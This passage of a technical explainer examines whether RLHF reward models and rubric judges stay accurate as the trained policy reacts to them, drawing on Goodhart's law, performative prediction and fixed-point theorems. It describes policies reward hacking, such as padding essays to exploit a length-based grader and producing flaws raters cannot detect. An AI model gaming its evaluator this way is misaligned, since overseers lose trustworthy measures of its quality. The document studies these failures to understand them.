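# Can a learned evaluator stay accurate when the policy it scores reacts to it?

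## How an evaluator and the policy it scores affect each other

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that scores the output of an AI system. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, rely on learned evaluators wherever a program cannot test success exactly, as it can with a sum. Deciding whether an essay is clear or medical advice is sound takes judgment, and people are too slow and expensive to judge every output of a training run. The evaluator estimates the output's *true quality*, which is what people would conclude about it on reflection. The AI system being trained is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards.

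Training a policy on an evaluator's scores shifts its outputs toward ones that score higher, and an evaluator that was accurate on the old outputs may not be accurate on the new ones. If developers refit the evaluator to the new outputs, the training target changes, and further training shifts the outputs again. This loop may never settle at a point where the scores are accurate, and even if it does, accurate scores at that point may not be useful.

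### Training an evaluator, and training against it

The commonest learned evaluator is the reward model of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard recipe. A rater reads a prompt and two completions and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, supposes that each completion has a hidden score $r$ and that the scores fix the odds of the rater's choice:

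$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-z)}$$

A reward model uses the difference between two completions' scores to predict which one a rater will prefer. Equal scores give each completion a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring one 73%, and a lead of two gives it 88%. To build the model, developers take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters to minimise $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$ over many comparisons, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the completion the rater chose and $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected. Because the formula uses only differences, adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to other scores. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, used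 comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

The policy then writes completions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring completions likelier. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the copy. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving: at $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of average reward pays for up to ten units of divergence. Part of the reason for the penalty is to protect the evaluator. As Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, it keeps the policy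 close to the outputs on which the reward model learned. It cannot hold the policy still, though, since a policy that never moved would learn nothing.

Automated graders that follow a rubric look different and work in much the same way. In the method of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each prompt comes with a checklist, and an LLM acting as judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. With $c_j = 1$ for a criterion met, $c_j = 0$ for one missed, and a weight $w_j$ for its importance, the reward is

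$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One study gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0 and optional ones 0.3, so an answer that meets one essential criterion but misses an optional one scores 1.0/1.3, or 0.77. The policy wrote sixteen answers to each medical or scientific question and learned from their scores. *RubricArmor* (2026) weights all criteria equally, so the reward is the fraction of criteria passed.

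A checklist with explicit items is still a learned evaluator if a model decides whether each item holds. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a model also wrote the 7 to 20 items for each prompt. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes training a dedicated rubric judge, which became the main source of reward. The team dropped the judge's "partially satisfied" verdict after finding that strong models and human experts agreed less often on that category. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues more generally that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics do the same job of scoring the quality of generated content.

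### Goodhart's law

The standard warning about such scores is Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Goodhart's original sentence when discussing how to give an AI system the right goals.

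Goodhart's law describes a tendency but doesn't specify its cause. *Embedded Agency* follows a 2018 classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who found at least four causes. In the regressional case, the measure is only loosely correlated with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the extremal case, optimisation leads to unusual situations where the correlation no longer holds. In the causal case, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial case, the policy manipulates the measure.

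These causes explain why a proxy fails under pressure. For an evaluator inside a training loop, it also matters whether the pressure changes the policy's outputs, the outcome the score is about, or the data from which the next evaluator learns.

### When the outputs move

If training changes how often each output occurs but not how good any given output is, statisticians call the change covariate shift. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) defines this as a change in the distribution of the inputs that leaves the probability of each label, given the input, the same.

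An evaluator that was correct on every possible output would survive any such change. Write $q(x,y)$ for true quality. The evaluator's average error on the policy's outputs is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\big|r(x,y)-q(x,y)\big|$$

and if every difference is zero, the sum is zero whatever the policy does. The policy may search for high scores wherever it likes, and it will find only high quality.

Real evaluators lack this property, partly because they have too little data. The raters compared outputs of the starting policy, so the data include almost no examples of completions that policy almost never produced, and the evaluator has to extrapolate to score them. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) analyses the resulting error in the favourable case, where some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the truth exactly. For a large class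 of such problems, ordinary fitting on the old data still finds the best predictor for the new data, and the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ examples. However, the factor multiplying $1/n$ is larger when predictions on the new data depend on parameters about which the old data carry little information. More data would still fix this problem, though perhaps slowly.

More data does not cure limited capacity. Ackermann and colleagues suppose that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgment, which seems the realistic assumption. Fitting is then a compromise, close where the training outputs are common and loose elsewhere. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the best parameters for the starting policy's outputs, $\theta^*$ the best for the current policy's outputs, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss on those current outputs. Then

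$$\mathcal{L}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}(\theta^*)$$

by the definition of $\theta^*$, and the two sides are typically equal only at the first training step. Unlimited comparisons from the starting policy would not close the gap, because $\theta^\circ$ is already what unlimited comparisons would give. Their remedy is to give each old comparison more weight the likelier the current policy is to produce its two completions. That moves the compromise to where the policy now is, without new labels. Ideally one would refit after every update of the policy. That costs too much computation, so they refit in stages.

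### When the outcome moves

A forecast about people may change what they do. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that changed the outcome it predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) begins with this argument and adds modern examples. When a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers take that road and it fills up.

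In a lending example from *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), a bank charges higher interest to a borrower with a high predicted risk of default, and the higher interest makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper that founded the field of that name, Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the bank's model is therefore not calibrated to the outcomes that follow when the bank acts on it.

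Even an evaluator that is correct on every case beforehand can be wrong once it publishes a prediction, because the outcome depends on that prediction. Let $R(\hat y)$ be the outcome that publishing the prediction $\hat y$ would cause. The prediction comes true only when $\hat y = R(\hat y)$, and the existence of such a fixed point has to be proved. Ordinary reward-model training mostly avoids this effect because scoring an essay doesn't change its quality. The effect could arise if raters saw the score before they judged, or if a published ranking influenced what users thought of a system.

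Researchers often use "performative prediction" more broadly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as any distribution shift that deploying a model causes, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner allow the shift to appear in the features of a case as well as in its outcome. This broader usage includes a policy that drifts towards high scores. In the standard model of people who game a classifier, each person picks new features $x'$ to maximise $f(x') - c(x, x')$, the score minus the cost of changing from the old features $x$. The KL-penalised objective has the same form, with divergence as the cost. The distinction between the two reactions still matters, because an evaluator that is right about all outputs stays accurate when only the outputs change.

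### When the training data move

Developers rarely leave an evaluator unchanged for long. Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, went through five rounds of RLHF, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many more rounds of training. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs and refit the reward model to them. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes the current policy as generating the reward model's training data.

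Refitting the evaluator restores its accuracy on the outputs the policy now produces, but it also lets the policy influence what the next evaluator learns. Outputs that the policy has stopped producing disappear from the new comparisons. The labels can also become less accurate. Gehrmann cites work by Wen and colleagues suggesting that reinforcement learning may produce errors that people find increasingly hard to detect. Raters would then approve flawed outputs, and the next reward model would learn to score those outputs highly. Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining can even reinforce the errors that a policy exploits. In their small-scale experiments, this was especially likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true quality.

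Some systems don't use separate rounds. *EvoRubrics* (2026) jointly trains the policy and the model that writes the rubrics for scoring it. A rubric may include criteria with negative weights for known patterns of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task.

### Calibrated, discriminating, or useful as a target

Whether an evaluator is still accurate after the policy reacts to it depends on the standard used. One standard is calibration. If an evaluator is calibrated, 70% of the outputs to which it gives a 70% chance of being good are good. This standard applies only to the outputs the policy produces now. A Bradley-Terry model's scores have meaning only as differences, so its calibration is measured on pairs of answers. When the model predicts a 73% chance that raters will prefer one answer, they should prefer it 73% of the time.

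Ranking outputs correctly is different from being calibrated. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of output pairs that it orders the same way as the true reward. Halving every score of a calibrated evaluator preserves this accuracy but ruins the calibration. Giving every output the average score keeps the evaluator calibrated but removes any ranking between outputs. Benchmarks for reward models mostly test ranking, and Gehrmann warns that they can therefore miss poor calibration.

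The goal of training is a policy of high true quality, and Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model's good ranking does not guarantee one. Their argument depends on reward variance, the spread of scores among the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. When the spread is small, the objective is nearly flat and the policy hardly changes. The time that true reward needs to rise by a given amount is at least of the order of the variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises this lower bound tenfold. Ranking accuracy does not measure the size of the gaps between scores, so a reward model can order every pair correctly and still improve the policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that gets almost every pair wrong. They prove this comparison only for a simplified policy in which each output has its own adjustable parameter, but their experiments on language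 models of up to 8 billion parameters gave consistent results. In some of them, training on a proxy with a wider spread of scores worked better than training on the true reward itself.

They also caution against measuring accuracy on a fixed benchmark, since training applies the reward model only to the policy's own outputs. If the highest scores are wrong, even a wide spread of scores doesn't prevent overoptimisation, in which scores keep rising after true quality has stopped improving.

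### A grader that sees only length

Suppose a grader's only input is length, and it is fitted to 100 essays. Fifty are long, and 40 of those (80%) are good. Fifty are short, and 20 of those (40%) are good. The grader gives each long essay an 80% chance of being good and each short one a 40% chance, so it is calibrated on these essays. It also ranks them roughly by quality. Of the 2,400 possible pairs of a good and a bad essay (60 × 40), it scores the good essay higher in 1,200, lower in 200, and the same in 1,000.

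Now the policy trains against this grader and learns to pad every essay. All 100 essays are now long, and 60 are still good. The old grader gives each essay an 80% chance of being good, which is 20 points too high. After it is refitted to the padded essays, it gives each one a 60% chance.

| | Average score | Essays that are good | Good–bad pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original essays, original grader | 60% | 60% | 1,200 of 2,400 (200 wrong, 1,000 tied) |
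| Padded essays, original grader | 80% | 60% | none (all tied) |
| Padded essays, refitted grader | 60% | 60% | none (all tied) |

The original grader was calibrated and could rank, but training against it produced no improvement. After refitting, the grader is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank anything.

A grader that correctly judged the full text would have stayed accurate, because padding a bad essay leaves it bad. For full texts, only the mix of essays has changed. But this grader uses only length, and padding has changed how length relates to quality. Long essays used to be good 80% of the time and are now good 60% of the time. If the policy had instead written more essays like those that were originally long, 80% of them would be good and the original grader would still be accurate.

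The policy may also change again after the refit. If the refitted grader gives 60% to every essay, including short ones, only the KL penalty still affects training, and it pulls the policy back towards its original mix of long and short essays. Length then becomes informative again, the next refit restores the scores of 80% for long essays and 40% for short ones, and the policy is again rewarded for padding. A low score for short essays would prevent this cycle, but the padded data contain no short essays from which to estimate that score. If the grader keeps its old 40% for short essays and $\beta$ is small enough, the policy keeps padding, and 60% remains accurate for long essays as long as the padding continues.

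## Theorems on whether a public prediction can come true

The length grader's difficulty, that correcting a prediction changes the behaviour it predicts, is an old one in economics. *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* (Leonard 2010) sets out the reasons Oskar Morgenstern gave in a 1928 book for thinking economic forecasting impossible in principle. Economic samples were too small and too mixed for statistical inference, and the regularities behind the business cycle were too loose. Consumers who heard a forecast would also change their plans and so make it false. Better data might help with the first two problems, but even perfect data would not stop people from reacting. Morgenstern contrasted the economist with the astronomer, whose predictions have no effect on the stars.

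Morgenstern compared forecasting to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each tries to guess the other's next move. If Holmes works out what Moriarty expects, he does something else, but Moriarty can work that out too. A forecaster who allows for the public's reaction has the same problem, because the public will also react to the corrected forecast. Morgenstern concluded that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman, 2014, *Fortune Tellers*).

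Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Supporters stay at home when the candidate looks likely to win and turn out when the candidate looks likely to lose, so each point of forecast above 50% lowers the vote by 1.5 points and each point below 50% raises it by 1.5. A forecast of 60% then produces a vote of 45%. If the forecast is corrected to 45%, the vote becomes 67.5%, and a forecast of 67.5% produces about 34%. Repeating the correction widens the swings until the forecast alternates between 0% and 100%.

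However, a forecast of 54% would come true. It is four points above 50%, so the candidate would lose six points, falling from 60% to 54%.

### The 1954 theorem

Two papers from 1954 gave general conditions under which a public prediction can come true even when people react to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices and distinguished private predictions, which nobody reacts to, from public ones, which may change what happens. Herbert Simon studied elections, in which a prediction may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect).

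The outcome is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $R(\hat y)$ is again the outcome that publishing $\hat y$ would cause. If $R$ is continuous, which means roughly that its graph has no jumps, the theorem guarantees that at least one prediction $y^*$ satisfies $R(y^*) = y^*$.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that Simon's argument for a single outcome can be drawn as a graph. The graph is a square with the prediction, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and the outcome it would cause on the vertical axis. Prediction and outcome are equal along the diagonal. If the outcome changes continuously with the prediction, the graph is an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge. The curve can't start below the diagonal or end above it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the prediction at that point comes true.

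In symbols, let $g(\hat y) = R(\hat y) - \hat y$. Then

$$g(0) = R(0) \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(1) = R(1) - 1 \le 0$$

and by the intermediate value theorem a continuous function that goes from at least zero to at most zero equals zero somewhere on the way. The bounded range matters as much as continuity. If the outcome were always one unit higher than the prediction, with no ceiling, no prediction would ever be right.

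When a forecast covers many outcomes, such as the prices of fifty goods, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces the drawing. It applies to any closed, bounded set that contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. Every continuous function from such a set into itself maps at least one point to itself.

Neither proof uses Morgenstern's chain of corrections. The philosopher Roger Buck assumed that the theorem did, and that it required the corrected predictions to converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood the theorem. In the election above, the corrected predictions move further and further from 54%, but a public prediction of 54% would still come true.

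### What the theorem leaves open

A forecaster who wants to publish 54% has to know how voters will react. If voters in the example reacted half as strongly, publishing 54% would produce a vote of 57%, and the correct forecast would be 55.7%. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, raises this objection to Grunberg and Modigliani, whose forecaster must know every equation of the economy, including how far people will believe the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. That seems too optimistic, because a private forecaster doesn't need to know how many people would believe a public forecast.

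There may also be several correct predictions. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers avoiding a traffic jam might, from people who do the same, as depositors in a bank run do. If every depositor copies the others and believes the forecast, a forecast of a run causes a run and a forecast of calm causes calm. Either forecast would be correct, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

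*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that a predictor scored on accuracy could then choose whichever self-fulfilling answer suited it. To prevent this, the paper has the predictor answer with a set of values and replaces Brouwer's theorem with the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which assumes that the response to the prediction preserves order rather than that it is continuous. An order-preserving map on a suitable collection of sets has a smallest and a largest fixed point, so a rule can select one of them in advance.

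Another objection is that people make discrete choices. The cosmologist John Barrow argued that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to such choices, and that Simon's proof was therefore invalid. Barrow is right that a fixed point may not exist when outcomes are whole numbers. For example, if a lone voter always does the opposite of the forecast, every definite forecast is wrong. In a large electorate, the error can be tiny. If changing the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than one vote, the argument from the drawing still yields a forecast within one vote of the truth. The error can be larger when many people switch at the same forecast.

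Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, asked whether a correct public prediction exists in a less contrived setting, a model of exchange under uncertainty. Even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### A response with a jump

Many institutions create jumps deliberately. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of success is below a cut-off. Suppose a student has an 80% chance of graduating with extra help and a 60% chance without it, and that counsellors help anyone with a prediction below 70%. Any prediction below 70% makes the true chance 80%, and any other prediction makes it 60%, so no single number is correct.

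One solution is to publish both numbers. "80% with extra help, 60% without" remains true whatever the counsellors decide, as long as the prediction affects the student only through the counsellors' decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) develops this approach for cases where no ordinary forecast can be correct, a problem sometimes called the prophet's dilemma.

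Perdomo's own mathematical example has a much smaller jump. There are no features to distinguish one case from another, and publishing $p$ makes the chance of the event

$$g(p) = \begin{cases} p + 0.01 & \text{if } p \le 0.5\\ p - 0.01 & \text{if } p > 0.5\end{cases}$$

Every prediction is wrong by exactly one percentage point. In Simon's drawing, the line runs just above the diagonal up to the middle, then drops and continues just below the diagonal.

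By choosing at random between two predictions, a forecaster can make the average prediction match the average chance of the event. Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin and publishes 0.500 on heads and 0.502 on tails, for an average prediction of 0.501. The event has a chance of 0.510 after heads and 0.492 after tails, which also averages 0.501. The forecaster has in effect filled the gap in the line by averaging points from its two sides.

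### Calibrated predictions for any response

Perdomo's main theorem extends this repair to predictions about individuals. Each person has features $x$, such as age and smoking history, receives a published prediction $p$, and then has an outcome $y$ between 0 and 1. The outcome may depend on $x$ and $p$ in any way, even discontinuously. The theorem assumes that the prediction does not change the features. For example, a prediction of heart disease may change a patient's future health but not their medical history.

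The predictor has to meet a standard called performative multicalibration. Choose a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of tests, each of which gives a weight $c(x,p)$ between $-1$ and $1$ to every combination of features and prediction. The predictor passes if, on the outcomes it causes, every weighted average error is small:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,p)\,(y-p)\big]\Big| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } c \text{ in } \mathcal{C}$$

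A test that gives everyone a weight of 1 checks only whether the average prediction matches the average outcome. Perdomo reads the 1954 papers as requiring this match. A test that gives smokers a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 makes the same comparison among smokers only. For yes-or-no outcomes, predictions pass a collection of tests exactly when someone using a matching collection cannot tell the real outcomes from coin tosses with the predicted odds. Even if the predictor changes the outcomes, to that person it looks like a good forecaster of outcomes it does not affect.

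The proof turns an algorithm for a harder problem into a predictor for this one.

1. Start with a game against an adversary. In each round the algorithm commits to a rule that turns features into a prediction, and an opponent who knows the rule chooses the features and the outcome. Several existing algorithms keep the total $\big|\sum_{t} c(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)\big|$ below a bound, $\mathrm{Regret}(T)$, that grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, whatever the opponent does.
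2. Replace the opponent with the real population. In each round, draw a person at random, publish the prediction and record the outcome. The guarantee covers an opponent who sees every prediction and tries to falsify it, so it also covers people who merely react.
3. Keep all the rules from $n$ rounds. For each new person, pick one of the rules at random and publish its prediction.
4. Compare the observed errors with the expected ones. The algorithm fixes each rule before that round's person is drawn, so the difference between the two averages zero given everything that came before. The running total of such differences is a martingale, and a standard inequality (Azuma–Hoeffding) limits it to the order of $\sqrt n$. Dividing by $n$ leaves an error of the order of $1/\sqrt n$.

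With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final predictor therefore satisfies

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,p)(y-p)\big]\Big| \le \frac{\mathrm{Regret}(n)}{n} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}| + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for every test at once. If $\mathcal{C}$ is a finite collection of tests that are continuous in $p$, an existing algorithm makes the first term at most $\sqrt{|\mathcal{C}|/n}$. With 100 tests, 100,000 people and 95% confidence, the whole bound comes to about 0.066, and a hundred times as many people would reduce it to a tenth of that. No method can improve on the rate in general, since merely estimating the bias of a coin has the same one.

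It may seem odd that an algorithm can withstand an opponent who moves last. The K29 algorithm, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005, does so with a running record of its past errors. Before each prediction it computes

$$S_t(p) = \sum_{i<t} k\big((x_t,p),(x_i,p_i)\big)\,(y_i - p_i)$$

where the kernel $k$ measures how similar the present case, with prediction $p$, is to each past case. A positive $S_t(p)$ means that predictions in similar cases have been too low. If $S_t(1) \ge 0$ the algorithm predicts 1, and if $S_t(0) \le 0$ it predicts 0. Otherwise $S_t$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and the algorithm searches for a $p$ at which it is zero. In all three situations

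$$(y-p)\,S_t(p) \le 0 \quad\text{for every } y \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 1$$

so the opponent cannot choose an outcome whose error points the same way as the accumulated error. The squared size of the accumulated error then grows by at most a fixed amount per round, and its size by no more than the order of $\sqrt T$.

The search for a zero relies on the intermediate value theorem, as Simon's drawing did. Simon had to assume that the world's response was continuous, but K29 requires only a continuous kernel, which its designer chooses.

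However, the tests that K29 can pass must also be continuous in the prediction. In the example with the jump, one test could give a weight of 1 to predictions of at most 0.5, and another could give a weight of 1 to predictions above 0.5. Any predictor, random or not, puts at least half its predictions on one side, where each is wrong by 0.01 in the same direction. One of the two tests therefore shows an error of at least 0.005, however much data the forecaster collects. The random mix of 0.500 and 0.502 is not strictly calibrated, since the event happens 51% of the time when the published number is 0.500. It still passes continuous tests because they give almost the same weight to 0.500 and 0.502.

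*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) handles discontinuous tests by randomising each forecast. Its guarantee assumes that the forecast and the outcome are drawn independently, so it does not cover outcomes that respond to the forecast drawn.

### Correct on average, with almost the largest possible error

Perdomo also uses the jump example to show that calibration can be of little use. A common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no events is squared error, the average of $(y-p)^2$, where $p$ is the prediction and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A prediction near 0.5 misses by about 0.5 either way, so its squared error is about 1/4.

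| Published prediction | Chance of the event | Chance minus average prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1% | +1 point | 0.01 |
| Always 0.25 | 26% | +1 point | 0.19 |
| Always 0.5 | 51% | +1 point | 0.25 |
| 0.500 or 0.502, at random | 50.1% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 1, at random | 50% | 0 | 0.01 |
| Always 1 | 99% | −1 point | 0.01 |

The calibrated mix has almost the largest error possible here, only 0.0001 less than the worst single predictions, 0.49 and 0.51. Predicting 0 or 1 cuts the error by a factor of 25 because either prediction makes the predicted outcome nearly certain. Perdomo proves that a multicalibrated predictor is performatively stable, meaning roughly that retraining on the data it caused would give no reason to change it, but in this example such a predictor is far from performatively optimal.

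Requiring fine-grained calibration forces the bad result. A forecaster who had to match only the overall average could publish 0 or 1 at random and have a correct average and an error of 0.01. That mix fails a test that gives more weight to higher predictions, because the predictions of 1 are slightly too high and the predictions of 0 slightly too low. A predictor that passes every continuous test almost exactly has to put nearly all its predictions next to the jump, where the event is close to a coin toss.

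Forecasts of 0 and 1 are equally accurate, but one makes the event rare and the other makes it almost universal, so their accuracy doesn't mean a forecaster should publish either one. If the event is heart disease, the choice between them matters far more than squared error. Perdomo notes that a loss function can include the outcomes people want as well as predictive accuracy.

### What carries over to a reward model

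A reward model that sees the whole answer usually has an easier problem than Morgenstern's forecaster, because its score doesn't change the answer's quality, so the response function is constant. If raters see the score before they judge, Perdomo's theorem applies directly to a fixed set of answers, and a yes-or-no verdict meets the theorem's requirement that outcomes be bounded.

The length grader's scores still affect the outcome they predict, because padding changes how often long essays are good. In the original 100 essays, 40 of the 50 long ones and 20 of the 50 short ones were good. Suppose the policy pads 2.4% of the short essays for every point by which the grader scores long essays above short ones. If the grader gives long essays 65% and short ones 40%, the gap is 25 points, so the policy pads 60% of the short essays, or 30 of them, of which 12 are good. There are then 80 long essays,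 52 of them good (65%), and 20 short essays, 8 of them good (40%). Both scores are correct for the behaviour they cause, but the policy still writes only 60 good essays out of 100.

The 1954 argument explains why such scores exist when the policy reacts gradually. If instead the policy pads every short essay when the lead exceeds 30 points and none otherwise, then with short essays at their true 40%, no score for long essays is correct. A score of 80% causes padding that lowers the truth to 60%, and a score of 60% stops the padding and restores 80%. The KL penalty favours a gradual reaction. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each completion a probability proportional to

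$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

which changes smoothly with the scores. Actual training only approximates this policy, and could react more abruptly if the policy discovers a new trick.

Perdomo's theorem carries over only in part, because a policy in training changes the inputs. But the game in step 1 lets the opponent choose the inputs, so a grader that predicted with K29 and received a trustworthy label after each prediction would have small weighted errors over the whole training run, no matter how the policy changed. This guarantee is weaker than accuracy on the latest policy, because scores that were too high early in training could offset scores that were too low later, unless the tests took the stage of training into account. It also requires a steady supply of labels, which people use learned evaluators to avoid.

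Step 3, which turns the whole run into one fixed predictor, fails for a policy. Picking a rule at random for each patient reproduces the errors of the separate rules, because a patient's outcome depends only on the prediction that the patient receives. A policy, however, reacts to the whole scoring scheme. For example, training on a random mixture of two graders, one that favours long answers and one that favours short ones, may leave answer length unchanged, although training on either grader alone would change it. The policy then gives answers unlike those on which either grader was tested.

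*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a similar conversion for the case where inputs react, and whole data points are drawn from a distribution that each deployed model produces. Its conclusion is about performative stability, a property of a model on the data its deployment produces. Stability alone does not make every score accurate.

More labels on the old policy's outputs are no substitute for updating the evaluator, because a reward model's limited capacity can keep RLHF from reaching the best policy however long training runs, as Ackermann and colleagues point out. A frozen evaluator can still do well in favourable cases. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge calibrated on four other models' answers continued to estimate a policy's accuracy closely as the policy's answers changed.

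Guarantees become harder to obtain as the reaction gets stronger. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) allows both inputs and outcomes to react to the predictor. The predictor outputs a set of answers that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, on the data caused by a performatively stable model. The strength of the reaction is measured by $L$, the most that the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the predictor. If $L$ may be 1 or more, no method using finite data can guarantee that probability in every such environment unless its sets include every possible answer.

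Their proof compares two worlds. In the first, the chance of an event is always 0.001 above the prediction, up to a ceiling of 0.999. In the second, it is always 0.001 below, down to a floor of 0.001. (The proof works for any small gap.) At any given prediction the two chances differ by at most 0.002, so a limited sample is not enough to reliably tell the worlds apart. That makes it hard to find the only prediction that comes true, which is 0.999 in the first world and 0.001 in the second. This is compatible with Perdomo's theorem, because every prediction in either world is within 0.001 of the chance it causes.

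Mahrous and Di Pietro show that guarantees are possible for $L$ below 1, but the data needed grows in proportion to $1/(1-L)^2$. Compared with $L = 0$, that is four times as much data at $L = 0.5$ and a hundred times as much at $L = 0.9$. In their example of people gaming a classifier, halving the penalty for changing one's features doubles the strength of the reaction. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ has a similar role in RLHF. If two completions start out equally likely and one then scores 0.1 higher, the ideal policy chooses the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 73% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

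Perdomo's negative result has a counterpart for reward models, although a score cannot make an answer good the way a prediction of 1 made the event likely. Suppose formulaic answers have a true quality of 0.3 and careful answers 0.7, and a grader scores formulaic answers correctly but gives careful ones 0.2. With a small enough $\beta$, the policy writes almost nothing but formulaic answers. The grader is then right about nearly every answer it scores, and its new data contain almost none of the careful answers that could correct its mistake.

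## Theorems on whether training reaches a truthful prediction

A true public prediction may exist without any training procedure finding it. Suppose an event has probability $0.2 + 0.5p$ when a forecaster publishes the probability $p$. A forecaster who starts at 0 sees the event happen 20% of the time and publishes 0.2 next. The event then happens 30% of the time, so the forecaster publishes 0.3, which raises the frequency to 35%. Repeating this moves the forecasts toward 0.4, where the forecast is true because $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$.

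A forecaster who knows about this influence, and whose pay depends on accuracy, would publish something else. Let $q = 0.2 + 0.5p$ be the event's probability and $y$ its outcome, 1 or 0. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big] = q(1-q) + (q-p)^2 = 0.2 + 0.1p$$

The term $q(1-q)$ is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows $q$, and $(q-p)^2$ is the cost of publishing a different number.

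| Published forecast | Chance of the event | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.30 |

The best-scoring forecast is 0, although the event happens one time in five when the forecast is 0. It scores better than the true forecast because it makes the event rarer and therefore easier to predict.

### Stable and optimal models

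Perdomo and colleagues gave general definitions of these two solutions in 2020. They describe the reaction to a model by a distribution map $\mathcal{D}$, where $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. In the example the only parameter is $p$, and $\mathcal{D}(p)$ is the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability $0.2 + 0.5p$. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss on a data point $z$. A model is performatively stable if

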